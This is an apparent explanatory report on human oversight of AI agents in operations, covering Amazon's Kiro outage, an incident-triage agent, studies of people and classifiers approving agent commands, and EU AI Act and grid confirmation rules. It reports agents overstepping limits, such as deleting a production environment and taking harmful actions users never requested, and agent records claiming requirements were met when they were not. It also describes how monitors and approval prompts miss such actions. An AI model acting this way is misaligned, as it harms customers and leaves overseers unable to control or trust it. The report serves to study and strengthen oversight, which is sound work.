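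AWS sells controls of this kind. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes a product, announced in the month of the outage, that uses fixed rules outside the agent's code to block unauthorised actions by customers' agents. A year later, AWS announced separate identities for agents, so that they don't have to use an employee's. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". That limit would not have prevented the December outage if the engineer's own access was too broad, because the agent needed less access than the engineer had.

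### Whether another reviewer addresses the cause

After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

The phrase could mean that a colleague approves either an engineer's access to production or each change. Reviewing access addresses the cause Amazon gives, if the reviewer compares the role with what the work requires. Reviewing each change leaves the role just as broad, but it could still have stopped the deletion. The colleague would only have needed to know that customers were using the environment, not to diagnose the original problem. That is an easier check than the one in Skitka's experiment, where adding a second person made no difference.

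The delay from human review would probably have been worthwhile. If each review prolongs a problem by ten minutes, preventing one 13-hour outage would make up for the delay from 78 reviews, ignoring any good changes that reviewers refused.

Under either reading, software has to enforce the review. If an engineer's permissions still allow them to make the change alone, the new rule has the same weakness as the old one. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. Such a ban needs an exception for emergencies, when the normal process for making changes may itself be broken. A second approval is most useful in those emergencies, but it is also hardest to get then.

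### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. During the longest one, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty software release.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

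Amazon gave a different account. It said that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

However, NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems, with two reviews before each release. These reports may be compatible, because if the reset covers all changes, Amazon could have added reviewers without adding a rule specific to AI.

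The wiki incident matters because a person was already in the loop. The AI tool only gave advice, and nothing happened until the engineer acted on it. Kahn and colleagues would call this an error of commission. Another reader might have found the advice equally convincing, since it came from Amazon's own documentation. A senior engineer could have caught the error by remembering that the system had changed since the page was written, a fact the agent lacked. But a rule that applies only to "AI-assisted changes" might not cover an engineer who reads some advice and then does the work by hand.

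Amazon also acknowledged that its systems let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting how far one change can spread would help whether the mistake came from a person, an agent or a wiki.

Reviewers also need time to read the changes. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo in which Treadwell and another senior executive encouraged staff to use Kiro. If AI produces more changes while fewer senior people are available to review them, each change will get less attention.

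People do not always check work they distrust. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

### An agent that mostly reads

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro uses an agent for *triage*, which means working out whether an alarm is real, what has failed and whom it affects. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is the team's own account.

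At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that responses from one of the AI models Kiro offers were stopping partway through. A program that watches the ticket queue started an agent to investigate. The agent has an index of 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation, and reads the full text of only the one that fits. It then queries logs and other records, using accounts that can read AWS resources but can't change them.

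The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It had found that customers were affected and had narrowed the cause to either a production bug or the way the system was adding capacity. It also recommended a next step. The engineer on call then had to type one sentence, such as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug".

Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the rest include actions such as posting to a ticket. Because reads are safe to run without approval, the team can require confirmation only for the other calls. An agent with a wrong theory then slows the investigation but can't delete an environment.

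Every claim on the ticket links to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check whether the result supports the claim. The engineer can also review the rejected explanations to look for a weak reason for rejecting one, or notice that the agent never considered the right one. Choosing between two causes requires more of the engineer than pressing Approve, although an engineer could still simply follow the recommendation.

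In another of Somarouthu's cases, an alarm seemed to indicate a shortage of capacity across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that two groups accounted for 96.5% of the errors, which led the team to a hidden bug in another system. But Somarouthu also writes that the remaining groups had no errors, which leaves 3.5% unexplained. Perhaps the agent could not match those errors to any group. An engineer could find out by opening the query, but would first have to notice the discrepancy.

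The agent's choice of which records to search, over what period and with which filters, is harder to check. A link proves that the agent ran a particular query, but doesn't show whether it should have run others. For ambiguous judgements, the team also consults models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. This could expose a mistake in reasoning, but if all three models are given only what the agent collected, they will also lack any evidence it missed.

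By the nuclear handbook's curve, an engineer who has just woken up and spends a minute reading the finished diagnosis is not making a second diagnosis. Somarouthu sees the engineer's role as weighing the judgement call and deciding, which mainly adds authority and local knowledge. That may be enough when a wrong choice only sends a ticket to the wrong team. If the next step is a risky repair, the engineer should use the links.

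### How the triage agent has failed

Somarouthu reports that putting every instruction into the agent's starting prompt stopped working at about the tenth playbook, so the agent now loads playbooks one at a time. Somarouthu also reports that long investigations can fail because the agent runs out of space in its context window.

Another failure involved the agent's memory. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and supplies it to every future session. The component that captures these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. A false correction could mislead every later investigation until someone removes it, whereas a bad restart affects one incident.

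The agent also corrects documentation that has misled it. This should reduce errors like the one in March, when an AI tool relied on an outdated wiki. But a mistaken edit could cause the same kind of error later, so the agent's ability to edit documents calls for more caution than its low immediate risk suggests. Engineers review the new playbooks the agent drafts.

The team has recorded hundreds of corrections across thousands of completed investigations, which shows that engineers do challenge the agent. But we don't know what fraction of its errors they catch, because nobody can count the errors they accepted. The 13-minute diagnosis and the share of reads measure speed and safety, not accuracy.

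The team also increasingly uses the agent to draft repairs, which a human must review. Its engineers will then have to judge both whether an explanation is convincing and whether a change is safe.

### Approving steps and approving outcomes

Huang argues that people express what they want as a task, while agent software asks permission for individual operations, and that harm can come from the operations combined. An instruction such as "Address the production bug" approves a goal without specifying the steps. If a person instead approves every step, they may never see where the steps lead, and a record might contain 47 approvals without showing their combined effect.

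Suppose an agent is dealing with a damaged database that is running out of disk space, and asks an engineer to approve three actions:

| Proposed action | Why it looks safe on its own |
|---|---|
| Stop copying data to the standby server, to reduce the load | Recent backups exist |
| Delete the backups, to free space | The standby server has a copy |
| Run a repair that rewrites the database's files | The team always keeps a spare copy |

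The engineer could check each reason and find it sound, or at least familiar. But by the third approval, the backups are gone and the standby copy is out of date. The engineer has approved three sensible actions without ever agreeing to the risk that, if the repair fails, the company will lose every order placed since the copying stopped.

Huang applies this argument to the Kiro outage, noting that nobody had authorised the agent to judge that deleting a production environment was the right fix. This fairly describes the gap between the task and the result. But the outage is a poor example of approvals adding up, because the engineers reportedly let the agent work without intervention. A request to delete the environment would have looked alarming by itself, so requiring confirmation for that one step might have prevented the outage.

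One remedy is to show the engineer the combined effect of all the changes since the incident began. In the database example, the engineer would see in the third request that no current copy exists. A dry run like Google's could supply some of this information if it started from the state left by the earlier actions rather than the normal state.

Another option is to let the agent prepare the whole change before anyone approves it. AWS describes a setup in which Kiro edits a separate copy of the code without asking permission at each step. A developer then reviews one finished change instead of dozens of commands, and the company's release system applies it only after approval. This works for repairs that engineers can express as code, provided the agent has no other way to change production while it prepares them. It is less suitable when each step depends on how the live system responded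 to the last one.

Huang also cites a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome. During an incident, the team may not know the cause or the right repair, but it can still specify the result it wants. "Cost Explorer works again" would be too loose a goal, because deleting and recreating the environment would meet it after 13 hours. The approval would also need limits on the repair, such as how long customers can be without the service and how many current copies of the data must remain.

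## Experiments on people approving AI agents' commands

An agent that asks before deleting a production environment protects customers only if the person it asks reads the request. In 2026 several research groups measured how well people check what agents do. Many studied coding agents, which can ask a programmer for permission hundreds of times a day.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

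Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. In manual mode, it shows commands to the programmer and waits for approval. In *auto mode*, a second AI model, called a *classifier*, allows or blocks commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two modes.

A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because the experimenters had changed only the displayed text.

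The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them caught the danger, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

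Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a tester to check the commands the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have looked harmless to most people.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue could explain the difference, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster from the start.

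*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. It reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined over time. Some of that could be reasonable, if the agents improved over those months or the reviewers learned which ones to trust.

### What the result says about incidents

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that customers can safely let it run without interruption. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were working on someone else's code in an environment where nothing of theirs could break. An engineer responsible for a live checkout would probably check commands more closely.

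Other differences, though, suggest that an on-call engineer would catch less. The testers were not handling an incident, so they had no outage to end and had not just been woken up. The planted command was also visibly dangerous, whereas a restart based on a wrong diagnosis looks just like one based on a correct diagnosis. An engineer could easily miss the mistake even while reading every word. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence that people click through routine prompts, but a poor estimate of how often an on-call engineer would catch a bad command. For comparison, confirmation in the online shop example was worthwhile only above a catch rate of about 19%.

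Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, so readers cannot calculate the full downside of either arrangement.

Data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

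By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off Claude Code's approval prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

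### A classifier instead of a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. Read-only actions and edits to files within the project went ahead without a check. For anything else, a fast filter gave a yes-or-no decision and erred towards blocking. If the filter blocked an action, the model checked it again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding.

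The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. An engineer who starts with the agent's summary of an incident could be misled by it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not approved overwriting the project's history.

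If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the classifier, with its false alarm rate of 0.4%, would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. This matters little in ordinary programming, because the agent usually finds another way, and after three blocks in a row it asks the user. During an outage, however, the time each mistaken block takes to work around prolongs the harm.

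The default rules also block releases to production and changes to shared systems, which include many of the mitigations that responders rely on. A company using such a classifier during incidents would have to list beforehand which mitigations the agent may use.

A classifier of this kind mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, and does not diagnose the fault again. If an engineer tells the agent to restart the payment service and the fault is elsewhere, the classifier could still allow the restart. It also can't detect that a colleague is moving a database by hand, and it has no authority to cut off four hundred customers.

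Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. The advice is sensible, but it assumes people will review carefully, and the company's own experiment suggests that an approval prompt alone rarely gets them to do so.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that in real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans.

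If people reject more plans because they read them more carefully, organisations should ask for fewer, larger approvals, because a plan shows how the steps fit together. In the case of the damaged database, an engineer who saw all three steps in one list would be more likely to notice the danger.

But the gap could arise without any difference in attention. A plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it over a single bad one. If users object to 3% of single steps, and the steps are independent, they would object to something in about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Rejecting a plan may also mean only asking for a small change. People who ask for plans may have harder tasks or be more careful, and a good plan removes some errors before the agent proposes any commands.

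The two percentages don't show how often people catch errors, because nobody knows how many of the commands or plans were wrong. An experiment could test whether people scrutinize plans better than single prompts by showing some people an error in a plan and others the same error in a single prompt.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put considerable effort into drafting plans with their agents and splitting work into small pieces, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked.

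Many of them also assumed that the agent had followed the plan. One, who looked at only the plan and the final result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had learned that an agent can make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. Approving a plan therefore protects the system only if something checks that the agent follows it. During an incident, software could do this by pausing the agent before any step outside the plan.

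The developers tended to trust agents more in areas they knew less about. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

### Checks that could not find the fault

People can work hard at checking and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the code had a fault that the automatic tests did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass these tests and still be wrong.

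Of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault and a usable result, participants fixed the fault in 28 (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
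| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without going through all of these stages.

In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would immediately see that the balance was not zero. Many participants instead ran tests that could not reveal the error. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal it.

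An approval screen for a restart proposed by an agent might work better if it asked the engineer what they would expect to see if the agent were wrong, then linked to that evidence.

Confidence was a poor guide to success. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rose with programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

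Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Finding and repairing a fault takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that a longer review catches more.

### A clearer display

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested better presentation as a possible remedy in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that finds information on the web.

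In the first study, the agent's long record of its steps overwhelmed people. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

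For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. The display also listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the evidence. People who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, not a meaningful difference in such a small study.

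The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the old display.

People who accepted a wrong answer became more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One likely cause is that the checklist showed a green tick whenever the agent's record indicated that the agent had met a requirement, even if it had not. Degani and Palmer had the same worry about electronic checklists in cockpits. A confirmation screen should therefore base its ticks on separate measurements where possible, and show the agent's own statements as unverified.

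### Attention as a limited budget

If people tire of requests, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A program called a guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The person's reliability r, their chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have received so far:

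r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The person catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds their capacity, C. Each request beyond C lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Turan compares a guard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. With a capacity of 25, one of the values Turan tried, the person who gets five requests never tires and would catch a dangerous action in any of them. The other person's reliability falls to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th, then stays there. If the dangerous action is equally likely to be in any of the five hundred requests, the chance of catching it is about 27%.

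This doesn't necessarily make the first guard safer, because it may have let the dangerous action run without asking anyone. It is safer only if its five requests include the dangerous action more than 27% of the time. Picking five of the five hundred at random would include it 1% of the time. Asking less often therefore helps only when the guard is reasonably good at choosing what to ask about.

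Turan also ran the model on 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, using scores from an AI model:

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send to the person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest share of actions to review was well over half, because this guard was poor at distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones. It was never safest to review every action.

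These results are simulated and, as Turan acknowledges, follow from the assumption that people tire in this way. The formula also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Their refusal rate later fell to 5%, which fits the general shape of the formula's decline, but nobody has measured the capacity of an on-call engineer. That capacity is probably lower at 3 a.m., and lower still for requests that need a diagnosis.

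### Rules that only ask again

Rules written in advance could save attention by settling routine cases. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan published beforehand. The 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assistant's assigned tasks.

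One group approved or refused each action individually. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
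|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18 | 60% |
| AI model sends some actions to the person | 10 | 54% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (plausible range 8 to 32 points), after adjustment for differences between participants and actions. The difference between the group with rules and the AI group was less certain.

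The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually agreed when the assistant asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The few "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to notice them.

The reason this group approved so much is less clear. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added participants to this group after the original random assignment, so the groups may have differed. Actions outside the assigned task were also sometimes welcome. Even in the group that decided everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

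The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on Turan's model alone. People who got 10 or 11 requests were no more careful than people who got 18. Eighteen requests in about ten minutes may be too few to tire anyone. If so, reducing the number saves time but does not improve the decisions.

A team that writes "ask the on-call engineer" beside every mitigation has made the same choice as most of Yan's participants. To reduce the engineer's work, the team has to decide in advance what to allow or forbid, for example by always letting an agent restart a web server and never letting it delete a backup.

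### Planting wrong proposals

An organisation could measure its own catch rate by occasionally sending its engineers a proposal that it knows to be wrong. Anthropic's experiment shows the basic method:

1. Someone who knows the service writes a wrong proposal, preferably based on a real past mistake.
2. The engineer receives it through the usual approval screen, among genuine requests.
3. The software makes sure that pressing Approve cannot carry it out.
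4. The software records the decision and immediately tells the engineer that it was a test.

The organisation also needs to know how often engineers reject correct proposals. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI models that review code, scores each reviewer by averaging the share of wrong work it rejects and the share of correct work it accepts. This score would also suit people. Someone who approves everything scores 50%, as does someone who tosses a coin, so the score reveals when confirmation is only a formality. An engineer who catches half of the wrong proposals and refuses 2% of the good ones scores 74%.

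If engineers catch 10 of 20 planted proposals, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Narrowing that range to between 40% and 60% takes about 100 planted proposals, so a team would have to pool its engineers' results. Pooling also makes it harder for managers to use the tests against individuals.

The choice of errors matters even more. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden faults, depending on the task. A company that plants only obvious errors will get a flattering figure that doesn't measure how well people catch subtle ones. It also has to choose proposals that its experts agree are wrong. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

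Tests may also affect the catch rate they are meant to measure. Participants in the coding experiment fixed half of the hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, engineers will be unusually alert just after learning that they failed a test. This is useful for safety, but tests placed close together will overstate the normal catch rate.

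A proposal planted to test an engineer could do real harm during a live incident. It may lengthen the outage by as long as the engineer takes to review it. It may also suggest a false cause, which the engineer then repeats to everyone on the call. If the engineer approves a planted restart, they will believe that the service has restarted when it has not, and the recorder may log a change that never happened. A fault in the testing software could also cause the wrong action to be carried out. Engineers who know about the tests may dismiss a genuine but surprising proposal as another test.

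These dangers are good reasons to keep planted proposals out of serious incidents. A company can use planted proposals in drills and routine maintenance, after telling staff that tests happen but not when. Drills leave out much of the stress, so they will probably overstate what people catch during a real incident. To learn about real incidents, the company can later have an engineer who was not involved judge a sample of the approved proposals, using only the evidence available at the time and without seeing the first engineer's decision.

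## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and power grid standards

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and rarely requires anyone to confirm individual actions. North American power grid rules require a spoken confirmation, but only to check that one operator heard another's order correctly.

### What Article 14 requires

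The Act's rule on human oversight applies to AI systems that it classifies as *high-risk* because of how organisations intend to use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of that rule, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

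- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. An agent with standing permission to restart servers could satisfy the article if its overseer could follow what it was doing, reverse its changes and stop it. But the oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a provider might need to build in a confirmation step for especially dangerous actions.

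Staying aware of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since students in Skitka's experiment still followed many wrong directives after experimenters explained the bias to them.

Stopping an agent in a safe state can be difficult. If an engineer stops it halfway through moving customers to another database, some orders may be in the old database and some in the new one. The provider has to design both the stop button and what happens after someone presses it.

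It is also unclear how a regulator should test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but would need an experiment, such as one with planted errors, to measure how often staff notice that something is wrong.

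### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The article does require confirmation for *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually from a distance. For example, an airport's cameras might match a traveller's face to a photograph on a watch list. Before the airport acts on the match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

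The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person concerned. It also allows the system's operator to be one of the two people.

Separate checks could avoid the problem in Skitka's experiment, where pairs sharing a screen did no better than people working alone. But the article doesn't require the second person to use different evidence or to decide before hearing the first person's answer. Two employees could comply with it and still make the same mistake because they looked at the same pair of photographs.

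EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Police still may not rely solely on a match from recorded footage to make a decision that harms someone's legal position, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority. They can start searching before they have it, provided they request it without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. This safeguard is weaker if police have already arrested someone, because deleting the data doesn't undo the arrest.

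### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if its intended use is as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission's draft guidelines interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical. The guidelines give these examples, among others:

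| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the building. |
| Manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure | No | It improves the service but has no direct safety function. |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety. |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions. |
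| Warns grid operators of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operators decide what to do. |
| Watches the grid's computer networks for intruders | No | It serves only cybersecurity. |

It is hard to see why the anomaly detector is high-risk and the outage warning is not, since both inform an operator who then decides. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the guidelines. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding an Approve button. Yet one of the European Commission's reasons for excluding the outage warning is that it doesn't act by itself. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats the examples and still calls the guidelines a draft.

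On this interpretation, Article 14 would not cover most of the agents in the earlier sections. An online shop is not critical infrastructure. A cloud company may be, but an agent that restarts its programs does not directly protect anything physical. Microsoft's automatic containment is cybersecurity software. The draft also leaves out safety components in nuclear energy production, and aircraft come under separate aviation law.

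The article is more likely to apply to an agent that controls pressure in a city's water pipes. Voluntary guidance on industrial control systems already recommends keeping a human in the loop, and the article would add a legal duty.

### When the duties begin

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for infrastructure and biometric systems on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Cooley reports that the resulting law came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among eight changes for companies to prioritise.

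The new dates appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including infrastructure and biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

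The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. They added to the definition of a safety component, specifying that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.

### Repeating an order to cut supply

Grid operators already work under binding rules on confirmation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, including the current rules on spoken orders, *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4). The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved these rules in 2015 in *Communications Reliability Standards*.

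Suppose a power line fails near a city, and the remaining lines will overload unless demand falls by 100 megawatts within ten minutes. An operator at the transmission control centre phones the local electricity distributor.

1. The transmission operator tells the company to cut 100 megawatts of supply in the northern district by 17:20.
2. The company's operator repeats the amount, the district and the time, though not necessarily in the same words.
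3. The transmission operator confirms that the repetition is correct. If the other operator had repeated "500 megawatts", the transmission operator would give the order again.
4. The company's operator opens the switches, and the customers lose power.

The first three steps are called *three-part communication*. *Communications*, the switching rules of the utility Snohomish PUD, also has speakers identify themselves so that each knows who is giving or receiving the order.

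Repeating an order back, as operators do in a nuclear control room, catches a misheard number but not a bad decision. If a sensor had falsely reported the line failure, the two operators could follow every step and still cut power to thousands of homes unnecessarily. COM-002 doesn't require the receiving operator to check the diagnosis. Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires the company to obey unless the order is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, so the company can't refuse just because it disagrees with the transmission operator's judgement.

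If the receiver doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the person giving the order must take alternative action.

One industry respondent argued, in comments on a draft published by NERC (2013), that having to repeat an order could "further exacerbate a tenuous operating condition". The final standard still requires repetition in emergencies. That seems right, because repeating an amount and a place takes a few seconds, while cutting the wrong district would leave the lines overloaded and more people without power. COM-002 also requires the organisations that give these orders to assess at least once a year whether their staff follow the protocols and whether the protocols work.

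### Authority to cut supply without asking

The transmission operator in the example doesn't need a manager's permission to cut supply. When NERC's standards became mandatory in 2007, TOP-001 gave transmission operators "clear decision-making authority" to take whatever action their area's reliability required. The current version requires them to act, either directly or by ordering others to. People hold this standing permission, and they can accept a loss on customers' behalf without consulting anyone during the emergency.

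The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows why that matters. In the hour before it spread, three important power lines in Ohio failed after touching overgrown trees. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had also failed, and the utility's operators did not realise how serious the situation was.

The joint US-Canadian task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, but only if it happened before another major line failed at 16:05:57. After that, the failures spread across the region within minutes, too fast for operators to stop them.

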